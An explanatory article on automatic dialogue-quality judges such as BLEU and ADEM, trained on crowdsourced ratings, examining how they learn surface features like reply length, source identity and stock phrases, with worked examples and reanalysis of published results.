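# Automatic judges of dialogue quality trained on crowdsourced ratings, and the surface features they can learn

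## How a judge is fitted to human ratings, and how it can learn the wrong thing

A learned judge of dialogue quality is a model that takes a conversation and a chatbot's reply and returns a score meant to match the rating a person would give. Its developers first collect ratings from people, usually paid workers on a crowdsourcing site such as Amazon Mechanical Turk or Prolific, and then adjust the model until its scores come close to those ratings. The judge can then score new replies without human raters. Researchers first wanted such judges for comparing chatbots, but developers now also use them to train chatbots. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they adjust a chatbot so that its answers score highly on a judge, which is then called a reward model.

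A judge can agree with people fairly well and still rely on something as trivial as length. If shorter replies happened to get higher ratings in the sample, the model may learn to score by length, which is much easier to pick up than relevance or truth. Length is then a surface feature, meaning that it predicts ratings but isn't what makes a reply good.

### Why counting shared words fails

Human evaluation is slow and costs money. Lowe, Noseworthy and colleagues (2017), in *Towards an Automatic Turing Test*, argue that researchers should always use it but cannot afford it for every combination of settings they want to try. The free alternative is BLEU, a score from machine translation. It counts the words and short word sequences that a candidate text shares with a reference text, and marks down candidates that are too short. For a chatbot, the reference is a human-written reply to the same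 context (the earlier turns of the conversation).

Scoring a text by its word overlap with a reference is reasonable for translation, where acceptable versions of a sentence tend to resemble each other, but good replies in a conversation don't have to. *How NOT To Evaluate Your Dialogue System* (Liu, Lowe and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of someone who suggests seeing a movie. The reference reply turns the idea down and asks for something active, while the chatbot accepts and mentions that a film about Turing is out. Both replies are fine, but the chatbot gets a BLEU score of 0 because they have no words in common.

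Liu and colleagues asked 25 computer science volunteers to rate replies from 1 (not appropriate or sensible) to 5 (very reasonable). They used 20 contexts from Twitter and 20 from technical chat about the Ubuntu operating system. Each context came with five replies, ranging from a random utterance to one that a person had written for the study. They then computed how closely each automatic score correlated with the ratings.

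Researchers usually measure how well a judge agrees with human ratings by correlation, which runs from −1 to 1, with 0 for no relation. Pearson correlation is the covariance of the two sets of scores divided by the product of their standard deviations, and it reaches 1 only if the points lie on a rising straight line. Spearman correlation is the same calculation on ranks, so it reaches 1 whenever the judge puts the replies in the same order as people do. Neither changes when a constant is added to every score, so a judge that scores every reply two points too high can still have a correlation of 1. But raters disagree with each other, so even a perfect judge falls short of 1. The highest correlation it can reach is called the noise ceiling.

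On the Twitter data, the best score was a version of BLEU that counts single words and pairs. Its correlation with the human ratings was 0.39 by Pearson and 0.36 by Spearman. The version with sequences of up to four words, which other researchers had been using on chatbots, reached 0.14 and 0.34. Almost all its values were practically zero, so they carried hardly any information beyond a weak ranking of the replies. On the Ubuntu data, no score correlated significantly with the ratings. Inconsistent ratings don't explain these results, since the ratings from two random halves of the volunteers correlated at about 0.95.

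BLEU was also sensitive to a surface feature, the difference in length between a reply and the reference. Single-word BLEU averaged 0.10 when the lengths differed by six words or more and 0.17 otherwise, while the human ratings barely changed.

Liu and colleagues ended by suggesting a model that learns from human ratings to give human-like scores. Walker, Litman and colleagues had proposed something similar in 1997. Their paper, *PARADISE*, suggested using a linear regression to predict users' satisfaction with a spoken dialogue system from task success and from what it called costs, such as the number of repair utterances. Once the regression was fitted, nobody would need to collect satisfaction ratings, though the paper warned against using the same formula for other systems or tasks. Liu and colleagues also worried that learning to judge replies might be no easier than learning to write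 them. If so, a judge built while chatbots are poor will be poor too, and it becomes important to know how a poor judge scores replies.

### What squared error asks for

Each training example consists of a context, a reply, a human rating and, for some judges, a reference reply. The judge turns the texts into a score. Fitting adjusts the judge's internal parameters to minimize the sum of the squared differences between scores and ratings. Lowe and colleagues fitted their judge, ADEM, this way.

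Suppose that *n* replies are alike in everything the judge can detect. It has to give them all the same score *s*. Call their ratings y₁ to yₙ and the average of those ratings *m*. Then

Σ(yᵢ − s)² = Σ(yᵢ − m)² + n(m − s)².

The first term on the right does not depend on *s*, and the second is zero when *s* equals *m*. So the judge does best by giving each reply the average rating of all the replies it cannot distinguish from that one. This average is called the conditional mean.

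A judge trained with squared-error loss that could detect nothing would give every reply the overall average, and one that detects a little will stay close to it. If a judge always predicts the conditional mean, which is the average rating of all the replies it can't tell apart, its correlation with the ratings equals the standard deviation of its scores divided by that of the ratings. At a correlation of 0.4, its scores spread only 40% as widely as people's do. Lowe and colleagues blame the loss for ADEM's scores being too near the average. That seems to me only half the explanation, because a judge that could tell good replies from bad would give extreme scores under the same loss.

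### A judge that measures only length

Suppose raters give every relevant reply a 5 and every irrelevant one a 1. Half the replies in the sample are short. Relevant replies make up 80% of the short ones and 40% of the long ones. If the judge can detect only length, its best scores are 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 1 = 4.2 for short replies and 0.4 × 5 + 0.6 × 1 = 2.6 for long ones.

| Reply | Share of sample | Raters give | Judge gives |
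| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Short, relevant | 40% | 5 | 4.2 |
| Short, irrelevant | 10% | 1 | 4.2 |
| Long, relevant | 20% | 5 | 2.6 |
| Long, irrelevant | 30% | 1 | 2.6 |

The judge's scores have a standard deviation of 0.8 and the ratings have one of 1.96, so the correlation between them is about 0.41. This is slightly higher than the best correlation achieved on Twitter in 2016, even though this judge has no access to the words of the conversation.

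A new chatbot writes only short replies, and 20% of them are relevant. The judge gives them an average score of 4.2, while people give them an average of 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.8. Collecting more ratings like the old ones would not help, because it would only make the estimates of the same two averages, 4.2 and 2.6, more precise.

### Two ways for a feature to get in

The raters in this example care only about relevance, which is correlated with shortness in the sample. Real raters may also like the surface feature for its own sake.

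The cleanest evidence for that comes from an experiment in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) that deliberately varied length. Participants saw a language model's answers to test questions with a long explanation, a short one, or only a phrase about how sure the model was. Longer explanations made people more confident that the answer was right, but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Their ability to do so stayed close to chance throughout. Participants estimated the probability that an answer was correct, not its quality, so applying the result to crowdsourced ratings requires a small inference.

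Tone has a similar effect. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) instructed models to answer either authoritatively or cautiously, and compared the errors that crowdworkers reported with the researchers' own careful annotation of a subset. The crowdworkers missed factual errors, especially in assertive answers. Assertiveness also correlated at 0.68 with the 1–5 quality scores from a separate group of workers, but the researchers could not determine whether assertiveness raised the scores or good answers came across as more assertive.

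Most data on what raters like don't show whether they liked a particular feature or something else that came with it. *Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) collected about 12,000 public votes on pairs of answers from chatbots with web search. Voters favoured longer answers. In a statistical model of the votes, citations irrelevant to the claim beside them had almost as large a positive coefficient (0.273) as citations that supported it (0.285). The mere presence of citations may have impressed voters, or the answers with irrelevant citations may have been better in other ways. The analysis is correlational, so it cannot distinguish between these explanations.

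The choice of raters also matters. In *SciArena* (2025), where researchers compare answers to scientific questions, supporting citations had a positive coefficient and irrelevant citations had a negative one. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (Hou, Daumé and colleagues, 2026) analysed 12,249 of those comparisons. An answer with one standard deviation more citations than its rival was 3.5 percentage points less likely to win when other measured features were equal. Length had no significant effect. A judge fitted to the public's votes and one fitted to the researchers' votes would probably have weights of opposite sign on the number of citations.

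A judge can also learn a surface feature that only accompanies quality. *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization* (Moya, Semendinger and colleagues, 2026) analyzes this case, assuming that raters ignore the feature completely. It studies direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a chatbot directly on people's choices between two answers, in a simplified setting where the implied score is a weighted sum of features and differences in score stay small. The surface feature still generally gets some weight. The preferred answers may have more of it on average, and it may also correlate with real quality, in which case some of the weight that belongs to quality goes to the feature instead. More data of the same kind does not remove this weight. The blog post *Tie training can make DPO/RLHF-trained AIs generalize better* describes a test with a small neural network in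 which the researchers reversed the correlations after training. Accuracy was about 25%, compared with 50% for random guessing, and stayed there as the training set grew from 2,000 pairs to 128,000.

This result applies only partly to squared-error fitting. A judge that detected relevance perfectly would put no weight on length, because length would not improve its predictions. But if the judge in the invented example has a relevance detector that is right 90% of the time, whatever the length of the reply, it will still score short replies 0.5 to 0.9 points higher than long ones with the same relevance label. Among replies that the detector marks as relevant, the scores that minimize squared error are 4.9 for short ones and 4.4 for long ones. Among those it marks as irrelevant, they are 2.2 and 1.3.

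A judge can learn to reward a surface feature because raters like the feature itself or because it accompanies quality, and the reason affects which tests will reveal the fault. If raters like the feature itself, their ratings are a flawed measure of quality, and a judge that reproduces them will pass any test that uses more ratings from similar people. When the feature only accompanies quality, the ratings are sound, and the fault will show up when the judge is tested on replies that have one without the other.

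### Four things to hold out

Developers test a judge on held-out ratings, which they did not use to fit it. What the test shows depends on which ratings they held out.

Researchers usually test a judge on replies held out at random. *Beyond Demographics* (2025), a study of models that predict individual people's perceptions of texts, calls this an instance split. The test texts are new, but the same annotators may appear in both the training and test sets. This test detects a judge that has memorised its training examples, but not the length-only judge, which would again score about 0.41 because the new replies come from the same mixture as the old.

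Holding out whole contexts is a somewhat stricter test than a random split. Datasets often contain several replies to one context, and a random split puts some of them on each side, so a judge can score better by having learned that replies to that context were rated highly. Lowe and colleagues kept ADEM's test contexts out of its training data. But length predicts ratings equally well in unfamiliar conversations, so this test also fails to detect a judge's reliance on length.

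The length-only judge's fault shows only when it is tested on a held-out chatbot, and then only in the average scores. The judge gives every reply from the new chatbot above the same 4.2, so the correlation within that chatbot is undefined. Suppose a second new chatbot writes only long replies, 90% of them relevant. People give it an average of 4.6 and the judge gives it 2.6, so the judge ranks the two chatbots in the wrong order. A held-out chatbot with the same habits as the old ones would not have exposed the fault, so passing one such test is weak evidence that a judge is sound.

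Lowe and colleagues ran a version of this test, leaving out one source of replies at a time. More recently, *Rich Insights from Cheap Signals* (2026) withholds every human rating of a generative model, then predicts that model's average human score or win rate. The method still uses automatic raters' labels of the model's output, so the model is not entirely new to it.

Last, developers can test a judge on ratings from people whose ratings were left out of training. The annotator split in *Beyond Demographics* does this, though the same texts may appear in both the training and test sets. *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?* (2019) reports that models for language-understanding tasks failed to generalise to examples from unseen annotators, although those annotators wrote the examples and did not rate replies. In *PEBS* (2026), a base reward model trained on the preferences of 1,113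 participants in PRISM, a dataset with people from 75 countries, picked the preferred answer in 64% of pairs from 278 other participants.

Testing a judge on held-out ratings from new members of the same crowd shows whether it has learned the tastes of particular people, but not whether it has learned a taste the whole crowd shares, since the new raters have it too. Detecting a shared taste requires ratings from a different sort of rater, such as specialists in the subject or people with time to check whether a confident answer is true.

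## ADEM: a judge fitted to ratings of Twitter replies

Lowe and colleagues built ADEM, an "automatic dialogue evaluation model", to compare the meanings of texts, whereas BLEU compares only their words. They trained it on crowdworkers' ratings of Twitter replies, then tested it on new conversations and on replies from sources that were not in its training data. It did fairly well on the new conversations but poorly on replies from the new sources.

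### The ratings

Twitter conversations cover many topics, and crowdworkers can judge them without special knowledge. The researchers collected four replies for each of 1,026 contexts, 4,104 in all. TF-IDF, a method that matches texts by shared words and gives rare words more weight, retrieved one reply from existing text. The Dual Encoder, a neural network that estimates how well a reply fits a context, retrieved another. HRED, a neural chatbot, generated the third word by word, and workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk wrote the fourth. The workers wrote new replies instead of reusing the reference reply so that ADEM could learn to compare the two.

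Crowdworkers then rated the overall quality of the replies from 1 to 5. Each worker rated four replies to each of 50 contexts and answered some attention-check questions. Every worker also saw the same set of five contexts, which let the researchers measure agreement with Cohen's kappa:

κ = 1 − (observed disagreement) / (disagreement expected by chance).

Kappa is 1 when two raters always agree and 0 when they agree no more often than they would by chance. The researchers dropped everyone who failed an attention check or had a kappa below 0.2. The remaining raters had a median kappa of 0.63, which overstates how well the original crowd agreed because the filter removed the people who agreed least.

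To stretch their budget, the researchers collected only one rating per reply, which lowers the highest correlation a judge could reach. If 0.63 approximates the correlation between two raters, a judge that exactly predicted the crowd's average rating of every reply would correlate with single ratings at about √0.63, or 0.79. This is a rough estimate, but ADEM's correlation of 0.436 is so far below it that noisy ratings can't be the main reason for its errors.

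The raters scored only overall quality. In two earlier trials, 18 workers had also answered more specific questions about 40 replies. They agreed well on whether a reply was on topic (a kappa of 0.57), but in initial experiments those scores correlated at 0.72 with overall quality and so added little. Kappa was only 0.05 for how much background a reader needed to understand the context, and 0.12 for how specific the reply was to its context. It rose to 0.31 when the researchers asked instead how common the reply was, a measure they called informativeness. They judged this too low and dropped the question, the only one that could have separated a thoughtful reply from a generic one. But the change of wording had more than doubled the agreement, so the low agreement was probably due partly to how the question was asked.

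### From three texts to a score

ADEM takes in the context, the reference reply and the reply it scores. An encoder turns each text into a vector (a list of numbers). The encoder has two layers of recurrent neural networks, which process a sequence one item at a time and update an internal state after each item. The lower network processes the words of each utterance and outputs a vector after the last word. The upper network processes those vectors in order, and its final state is the vector for the whole text.

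Lowe and colleagues had few ratings, so they trained the encoder without them, as part of VHRED, a chatbot that learns to predict the next utterance in a conversation. An encoder trained this way should give similar vectors to contexts that tend to receive similar replies. They then left the encoder unchanged. Its vectors had 2,000 entries, too many for so few ratings, so they reduced them to 50 entries with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which the vectors vary most.

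With **c** for the context vector, **r** for the reference reply and **r̂** for the reply under test, the score is

score = (**c**ᵀM**r̂** + **r**ᵀN**r̂** − α) / β.

M and N are 50 × 50 matrices. M transforms the reply's vector, and the product of the result with the context vector **c** is large when the two point in similar directions. N does the same for the comparison with the reference reply. The constants α and β bring the initial scores into the range from 1 to 5. M and N start as identity matrices, which leave a vector unchanged, so an untrained ADEM measures only raw similarity. Raw similarity had almost no correlation with human ratings on the test data (Pearson −0.010), so all of ADEM's agreement with people comes from training the 5,000 entries of M and N.

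Fitting adjusts those entries to minimize

Σ(score − human rating)² + γ‖θ‖₂,

where θ stands for all the entries together and γ is 0.075. The second term is a regularizer, which penalizes large entries. It is needed because 2,872 training replies could not otherwise pin down 5,000 numbers, and ADEM would fit the quirks of individual ratings. The researchers kept 616 more replies for choosing settings and another 616 for the final test, with no test context in the training data.

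ADEM can reward a surface feature of the reply regardless of the conversation, even though its formula has no term for the reply alone. Each context vector is the average context **c̄** plus a remainder, so the score contains **c̄**ᵀM**r̂**, which depends only on the reply. Unless the average vectors are zero, fitting can use this part to reward any property that the encoder records in the reply's vector. Length is probably one such property, since Lowe and colleagues propose removing information about it from ADEM's vectors.

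### Agreement over replies and over sources

On the 616 test replies, ADEM's scores had a Pearson correlation of 0.436 with the ratings and a Spearman correlation of 0.428. ROUGE, a word-overlap score based on the longest series of words that two texts share in the same order, had a Pearson correlation of 0.147. BLEU, computed on single words and word pairs, had a Pearson correlation of 0.120.

The gap is wider than the 2016 results suggest, because BLEU's apparent success then came largely from formatting. In the data of Liu and colleagues, every utterance began with a speaker marker, which BLEU counted as a shared word. When Lowe and colleagues removed the markers, the Pearson correlation between human ratings and BLEU on single words and pairs fell from 0.39 to 0.08 and was no longer significant. So even a formula that nobody had fitted to ratings could agree with people for an irrelevant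 reason.

ADEM's correlation fell from 0.436 to 0.363 when it compared the reply only with the context, and to 0.360 when it compared the reply only with the reference reply. The choice of encoder mattered more, since using vectors from a network trained to predict hashtags lowered the correlation to 0.287. More ratings of the same kind would probably not have helped much, because in a separate experiment ADEM reached 0.391 with half the training data and 0.395 with all of it. The difference between 0.395 and 0.436, both obtained with the full data, gives an idea of how much the result can vary between runs.

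For system-level correlation, the researchers averaged the scores of each source's replies and compared those averages with people's. ADEM reached a correlation of 0.954, with a p-value of 0.046, but there were only four sources, counting the human writers as one. With four points, the p-value of a Pearson correlation is exactly 1 minus its absolute value, so the correlation had to exceed 0.95 to be significant at the 0.05 level. Four points are also weak evidence of where ADEM would rank another chatbot.

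The ranking was also fairly easy, because raters gave low scores to the two retrieval methods, higher ones to HRED and the highest to people. *Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics* (2022) criticizes the usual system-level test because it gives credit for ranking pairs of systems that differ widely in quality. Researchers who use a judge usually want to compare chatbots of similar quality. A single unusual system can also distort the Pearson correlation, as *Analyzing and Evaluating Correlation Measures in NLG Meta-Evaluation* (2024) notes, citing work on machine translation. BLEU had once reached a correlation of 0.99 on five translation systems.

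### Recognizing the source instead of the quality

ADEM's correlation of 0.436 comes from pooling the test replies from all four sources. *Ties Matter* (2023), a study of how to check translation metrics, calls this "no-grouping", as distinct from calculating a correlation for each text being translated or for each system and then averaging. The choice makes a large difference here because the four sources differ in quality. A judge can do well on pooled replies by recognizing which source a reply came from, even if it can't tell that source's good replies from its bad ones.

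An invented example shows how well a judge can do by learning only which source each reply came from. Four sources supply equal numbers of replies. People rate the replies from two sources 2 on average and those from the other two 3, and the ratings within each source have a standard deviation of 1.2. The source averages have a standard deviation of 0.5, so the standard deviation of all the ratings is √(0.5² + 1.2²) = 1.3. A judge that gives every reply its source's average rating has a pooled correlation of 0.5/1.3, or 0.38, and a system-level correlation of 1. But a developer can't use it to find the good replies from one chatbot, because it gives them all the same score.

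Real judges fall somewhere between this one and a judge that detects only quality. In general,

r(pooled) = r(between) × √(b₁b₂) + r(within) × √((1 − b₁)(1 − b₂)).

Here b₁ is the share of the variance in the judge's scores that lies between sources, and b₂ is the same share for the human ratings. r(between) is the correlation of the source averages, and r(within) is the correlation after subtracting each source's average from its replies' scores and ratings. A high pooled correlation can come from either term. Recognizing the sources would still help the judge if the correlation were calculated separately for each context, because each context in ADEM's data has one reply from every source. Only the correlation within a source excludes this advantage.

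The closest ADEM experiment to this left out one source of replies. Lowe and colleagues trained ADEM on the other three sources, then computed its correlation on the whole test set and on replies from the omitted source alone.

| Source left out of training | Pearson, whole test set | Pearson, missing source only |
| --- | --- | --- |
| TF-IDF | 0.409 | 0.196 |
| Dual Encoder | 0.373 | 0.027 |
| HRED | 0.396 | 0.148 |
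| Human writers | 0.298 | 0.148 |
| Average | 0.369 | 0.130 |

The test shows a weak positive correlation between ADEM's scores and human ratings on unfamiliar sources. The correlations in the last column average 0.130, with a margin of error of about 0.08, so the true value is probably not zero, but a correlation of that size accounts for less than 2% of the variance in ratings. Lowe and colleagues conclude that ADEM generalizes to every source except the Dual Encoder, but there is too little data per source to support that distinction. Each figure is based on about 154 replies, which gives it a margin of error of roughly 0.16. The two values of 0.148 miss the usual threshold for significance, and chance could explain the gap between 0.196 and 0.027.

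The researchers were reassured by the whole-test-set column, where the average correlation of 0.369 is close to the 0.384 that ADEM reached when they removed a random quarter of the training data. But three-quarters of those test replies come from sources that ADEM had trained on, and the correlation again includes differences between sources. Leaving out the human writers lowered the correlation most, to 0.298. This drop would be expected if much of ADEM's pooled correlation came from recognizing human replies, though losing the best replies from the training data could hurt it in other ways.

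Part of the drop from 0.369 to 0.130 may be due to a narrower range of quality among the replies. Correlation depends on how widely the quantities vary, so the same judge making the same errors will show a lower correlation when the replies vary less. If nearly all TF-IDF replies are bad, there is little difference in quality for any judge to detect. Bland and Altman (2011), in *Correlation in restricted ranges of data*, discuss a study of 150 diabetic patients in which waist size and body mass index correlated at 0.85, while the correlations within separate bands of body mass index differed. Employment researchers face the same problem because they can measure job performance only among people who were hired. *Does IQ Really Predict Job Performance?* describes a correction that doubles the correlation when a sample varies half as much as the population.

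It is possible to work out how much narrowing ADEM would need. If scores and ratings follow the same straight line in every source, with the same scatter around it, the correlation in the narrower group is

r′ = ru / √(1 − r² + r²u²),

where u is the standard deviation of the judge's scores in that group divided by their standard deviation overall. To get from 0.369 to 0.130, u has to be about 0.33. ADEM's scores for a single source would then spread only a third as widely as its scores for all four. That leaves about nine-tenths of their variance between sources, which would make ADEM mainly a detector of sources after all. So a narrower range probably explains some of the drop, but if it explained all of it, the explanation would no longer be very innocent.

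The within-source correlation of an ADEM trained on every source would help most, because it would separate the effect of an unfamiliar source from the effect of looking at one source at a time. Lowe and colleagues don't report it. They released the code and a trained model but had to withhold the ratings under the project's ethics policy, so outsiders can't calculate it.

### Length and the attempt to remove it

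The length of a reply can help identify its source. Lowe and colleagues knew that length could be a problem. They write that people tend to rate short replies higher than long ones, because short replies are often more generic and so fit more contexts. As evidence, they give a Pearson correlation of 0.27 between length and human score on the test set. But a positive correlation means that longer replies got higher ratings, so they may have left out a minus sign or reported only the size of the correlation. One of the researchers later wrote on ML Retrospectives that the human replies were biased towards being short and that early versions of ADEM did well by scoring short replies highly, which makes a negative correlation more likely.

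The paper's appendix describes human ratings as roughly independent of length, based on a test of how much each reply's length differed from the reference reply's. The test split the replies by whether this difference was more than six words. People's average scores were almost the same in both groups (2.67 and 2.70), as were ADEM's (2.07 and 2.02). But a reply ten words shorter than the reference and one ten words longer land in the same group, so the test can't detect a preference for short replies. ADEM's averages are also about 0.6 below people's, an error that correlation doesn't measure.

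To keep ADEM from using length, the researchers sorted the training replies into bins by score and length, then sampled some bins more often to give each score a balanced mix of lengths. The earlier example of the length-only judge shows why this should work. Using that sample's long 5s twice and its short 1s three times gives equal numbers of short and long replies at each score. The judge then does best by scoring every reply about 3.3, because length no longer helps predict the score.

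Repeating the short, badly rated replies adds no new examples of them, and in a dataset this small some bins must have held very few. Balancing length also does not balance other surface features, so if generic replies get higher ratings than specific ones of the same length, ADEM can still learn to prefer the generic ones. The researchers rebalanced only the training data, so length still predicted the ratings in the test set, and a version of ADEM that kept some preference for short replies would have scored better there.

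The square of a Pearson correlation is the share of variance that a linear prediction explains. Length alone explains 0.27², or about 7%, of the variance in the test ratings, and ADEM explains 0.436², or about 19%. Length therefore predicts the ratings much better than ROUGE (about 2%) and nearly as well as the version of ADEM with the hashtag encoder (about 8%). But ADEM must have used more than length, because even if it captured everything that length predicts, at least 12 of its 19 percentage points would have to come from elsewhere. They could come from relevance, but also from other features that reveal a reply's source.

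Beating such a simple feature is notable in this field. *Spurious Correlations in Reference-Free Evaluation of Text Generation* (2022) found that recent learned metrics agreed with people less well than simple spurious features did in almost all the settings it examined. The metrics for factual accuracy did especially badly on the most important comparisons, which were between summarizers that were faithful to the source and also used their own words.

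The versions of ADEM without the context or without the reference reply could each still compare the reply with the other text, so neither shows how much of the 0.436 correlation a judge could get from the reply alone. A version that read only the reply would have been a sharper test. Machine translation researchers now use judges of this kind, called sentinel metrics. *Don't Sweat the Small Stuff* (2025) describes one that scores a translation without access to the original text, and a good metric should beat it easily. In *Guardians of the Machine Translation Meta-Evaluation*, Perrella, Proietti and colleagues (2024) used sentinels to show that the standard checks favour metrics trained to imitate human ratings. They suspect that even leading metrics rely on spurious correlations in their training data.

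A few examples in the paper's appendix suggest that some preference for short replies remained. To illustrate where ADEM succeeded and failed, Lowe and colleagues drew nine replies at random from groups where it disagreed with the word-overlap scores or with people. ADEM had scored six of them highly, and all six have five words or fewer. One was "king james", in a conversation about college relationships, which the rater had given a 1. Another was "i will do", which the rater had given a 5. The other three, which the rater liked and ADEM didn't, have at least eight words each. The sample is small, and the way it was selected could help explain the difference in length. The six came from replies with little word overlap with the reference and the three from replies with a lot, and a longer reply has more chances to share words. But the researchers also suggest that ADEM may have scored some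 of the bad replies highly because they were short.

### Generic replies

Lowe and colleagues considered a bias toward generic replies more basic than the effect of length, and removing the effect of length would not have fixed it. People often give generic replies high scores because such replies suit many contexts, so a judge that predicts people's scores will do the same. The researchers took this from earlier work on short conversations and did not measure how generic the replies in their own data were. If they are right, the bias is already in the ratings, and a more accurate ADEM would have it too.

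They suggested two remedies for future work. One is to remove information about length from ADEM's vectors. This might help with "i will do", but not with a long reply that says equally little. The other is to combine ADEM with a second model that scores how hard a reply is to tell apart from human writing, on the theory that generic replies are easy to identify as a chatbot's. Whether this works depends on the human writing used for comparison. The human replies in this dataset came from paid workers and tended to be short, so the second model could easily have learned to reward shortness too.

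## What ADEM had learned: outside tests and its author's retrospective

Lowe and colleagues had released a trained ADEM, so anyone could test it on new replies. In *Re-evaluating ADEM*, Sai, Das Gupta and colleagues (2019) ran it on short Twitter conversations in which three crowdworkers had given the last reply an average of at least 4 out of 5. ADEM gave these good replies an average of 2.75, with a standard deviation of 0.34.

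A low average and a narrow range of scores don't affect correlation, so neither would matter if bad replies reliably scored lower than good ones. To test this, the researchers made the good replies worse in various ways and scored them again.

| Reply given to ADEM | Average score | Scored above the original | Correlation with the original's score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 2.75 | – | – |
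| Punctuation removed | 2.85 | 64% | 0.55 |
| Words in reverse order | 2.75 | 49% | 0.52 |
| Words jumbled | 2.73 | 47% | 0.68 |
| Some words repeated | 2.70 | 38% | 0.91 |
| Only the nouns kept | 2.73 | 51% | 0.29 |
| "fantastic! how are you?" | 3.18 | 87% | 0.34 |

Reversing the word order of replies changed their ADEM scores a good deal, but it raised them about as often as it lowered them, and the average stayed the same. The correlation between the original and reversed scores was 0.52; it would have been 1 if word order had no effect. Removing the punctuation changed the scores almost as much, although people who rated 150 of those replies still gave them 4.83 on average. Repetition usually lowered the score, but only by 0.05 on average.

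Other bad replies scored as well or better. Replies that just repeated the context averaged 3.03, higher than the good replies. Those from a chatbot that the researchers had deliberately undertrained averaged 2.64. If both sets of scores follow bell curves of about the same width, a randomly chosen good reply would outscore a randomly chosen reply from this chatbot only about 59% of the time.

### Stock phrases

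ADEM scored "Fantastic! how are you?" higher than the reference reply in 86.93% of conversations. Because the phrase is the same in every conversation, its average score measures the part of ADEM's formula that depends only on the reply. ADEM therefore rewarded something about the phrase itself, regardless of the conversation.

It is hard to tell what that was. Shortness can't be the whole explanation, because "I will do" averaged 2.69 and "I'm sorry, can you repeat?" averaged 2.65, both slightly below the good replies. The second is also very generic, so the bias toward generic replies that Lowe and colleagues expected doesn't explain the difference either.

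The correlation of 0.34 in the last row is also odd, because it means that two replies with nothing in common tended to score high in the same conversations. ADEM's score therefore depended partly on the conversation rather than the reply. Scores correlated less with the originals when replies were reduced to their nouns than when they were replaced entirely with the stock phrase.

Later judges have the same weakness. Deriu, Tuggener and colleagues (2022), in *Probing the Robustness of Trained Metrics for Conversational Dialogue Systems*, tested several on DailyDialog, a collection of everyday conversations. One version of a judge called USR gave replies that copied the context an average score of 0.998 out of 1, and human replies 0.928. Another judge, MAUDE, gave 0.985 to a fixed question about what kind of car the other person had bought, and 0.898 to human replies. USR was trained without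 human ratings, so biased raters can't be the only cause of this weakness.

### What follows from a linear score

Sai and colleagues blame ADEM's formula. For a given context and reference reply, the formula reduces to

score = **a**ᵀ**r̂** − b,

where **r̂** is the reply's vector, b is a constant, and **a** is a vector computed from the context, the reference reply and the fitted matrices. The score is linear in **r̂**. If two replies score s₁ and s₂, a reply whose vector lies a fraction t of the way from the first to the second must score

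(1 − t)s₁ + ts₂.

This is a real limitation, and it holds for any encoder. Suppose accepting an invitation and declining it both deserve a 5, and the vector of a muddled reply lies halfway between theirs. If ADEM gives both good replies a 5, it must also give the muddled one a 5. The researchers extend this to every vector in the space that two good replies span. That claim is too strong, because the formula guarantees a high score only on the straight line between them. Whether bad replies lie on that line depends on the encoder.

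Sai and colleagues also claim that the formula forces the vectors together, which makes the scores cluster. As evidence, they measured conicity, the average cosine similarity between each vector and the mean vector. Conicity is 1 when every vector points the same way. ADEM's vectors for 200,000 Twitter replies had a conicity of 0.59. Earlier work on knowledge graphs had found high conicity in models that, like ADEM, multiply vectors to get a score. Sai and colleagues argue that such a model can separate two replies more sharply by moving their vectors closer, because the same difference in score then occurs over a shorter distance.

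This argument doesn't work for ADEM. Lowe and colleagues had fixed the encoder before they fitted the matrices, so the ratings never moved a single vector. The algebra has a problem as well. The difference in score per unit of distance is

(s₂ − s₁) / ‖**r̂**₂ − **r̂**₁‖ = **a**ᵀ**u**,

where **u** is a vector of length 1 pointing from the first reply to the second. This can never exceed the length of **a**. Moving the replies together shrinks the difference in score along with the distance, so nothing is gained.

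Squared-error training, combined with ADEM's weak ability to tell good replies from bad, explains the narrow spread of its scores better than linearity does. Linearity doesn't limit the spread, since doubling both matrices and adjusting α to keep the average the same would double it without changing any correlation with human ratings.

The conicity figure helps explain the stock phrase. It means that the average reply vector is well away from zero, and the average context vector probably is too, because it comes from the same encoder. Under that condition, ADEM can give a reply a high score regardless of the conversation.

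The word-order results depend on the encoder and the training data. A linear score could have penalized scrambled sentences if the encoder had separated their vectors from those of normal sentences in a consistent direction. But the encoder was trained on real tweets, and about three-quarters of the replies that the crowdworkers rated were written by people, including those from the retrieval methods, which returned existing human text. ADEM therefore had hardly any scrambled replies from which to learn a penalty.

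### Searching for overrated replies

A linear score also rises without limit in one direction, which makes overrated replies easier to find. For each conversation, Sai and colleagues calculated a vector that would score between 4.6 and 4.9, then looked for real messages with similar vectors in a collection of 470,000 tweets from customer service conversations. The best of these messages averaged 3.62. Scoring the whole collection and taking the top message for each conversation instead gave an average of 3.93.

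People gave the replies that ADEM scored highest an average rating of 1.9, on 250 samples. The researchers had also asked them to rank ADEM's top five replies to each context, but most were so bad that the raters had no preference. In one conversation, where somebody was getting over a cold, ADEM gave 2.9 to a sympathetic reply that a person rated 5, and 3.9 to an offer of something autographed, which the person rated 1.

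This test is harsh because almost none of the 470,000 messages suits any given conversation, so the highest-scoring message is usually one the judge has badly overrated. Even a much better judge would do worse here than on ordinary replies. But a developer who uses a judge to choose the best of many candidate replies does the same thing on a smaller scale, so the result is stronger evidence against that use than against comparing chatbots by their average scores.

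### A student's check and a hurried crowd

Ryan Lowe, the first author of the ADEM paper, later published a critical account of it on ML Retrospectives. As far as Lowe knew, nobody had ever used ADEM to evaluate their own chatbot. The account includes results from a student who had written to the team after scoring 84 hand-made replies in seven groups. Four of the groups crossed relevance with length:

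| | Short | Long |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Relevant | 3.5 | 3.1 |
| Irrelevant | 3.5 | 2.7 |

The true replies averaged 3.1. The generic replies and the ones that the student called "trash" each averaged 2.9, higher than the long irrelevant replies.

Short replies scored 0.6 higher than long ones on average, while relevant replies scored only 0.2 higher than irrelevant ones. Relevance made a difference of 0.4 among long replies but none among short ones. With about a dozen replies in each group, differences of less than about 0.3 could easily be chance. These results fit the suspicion that ADEM still favoured short replies after the researchers had rebalanced its training data, though the stock phrases show that short replies did not always score well.

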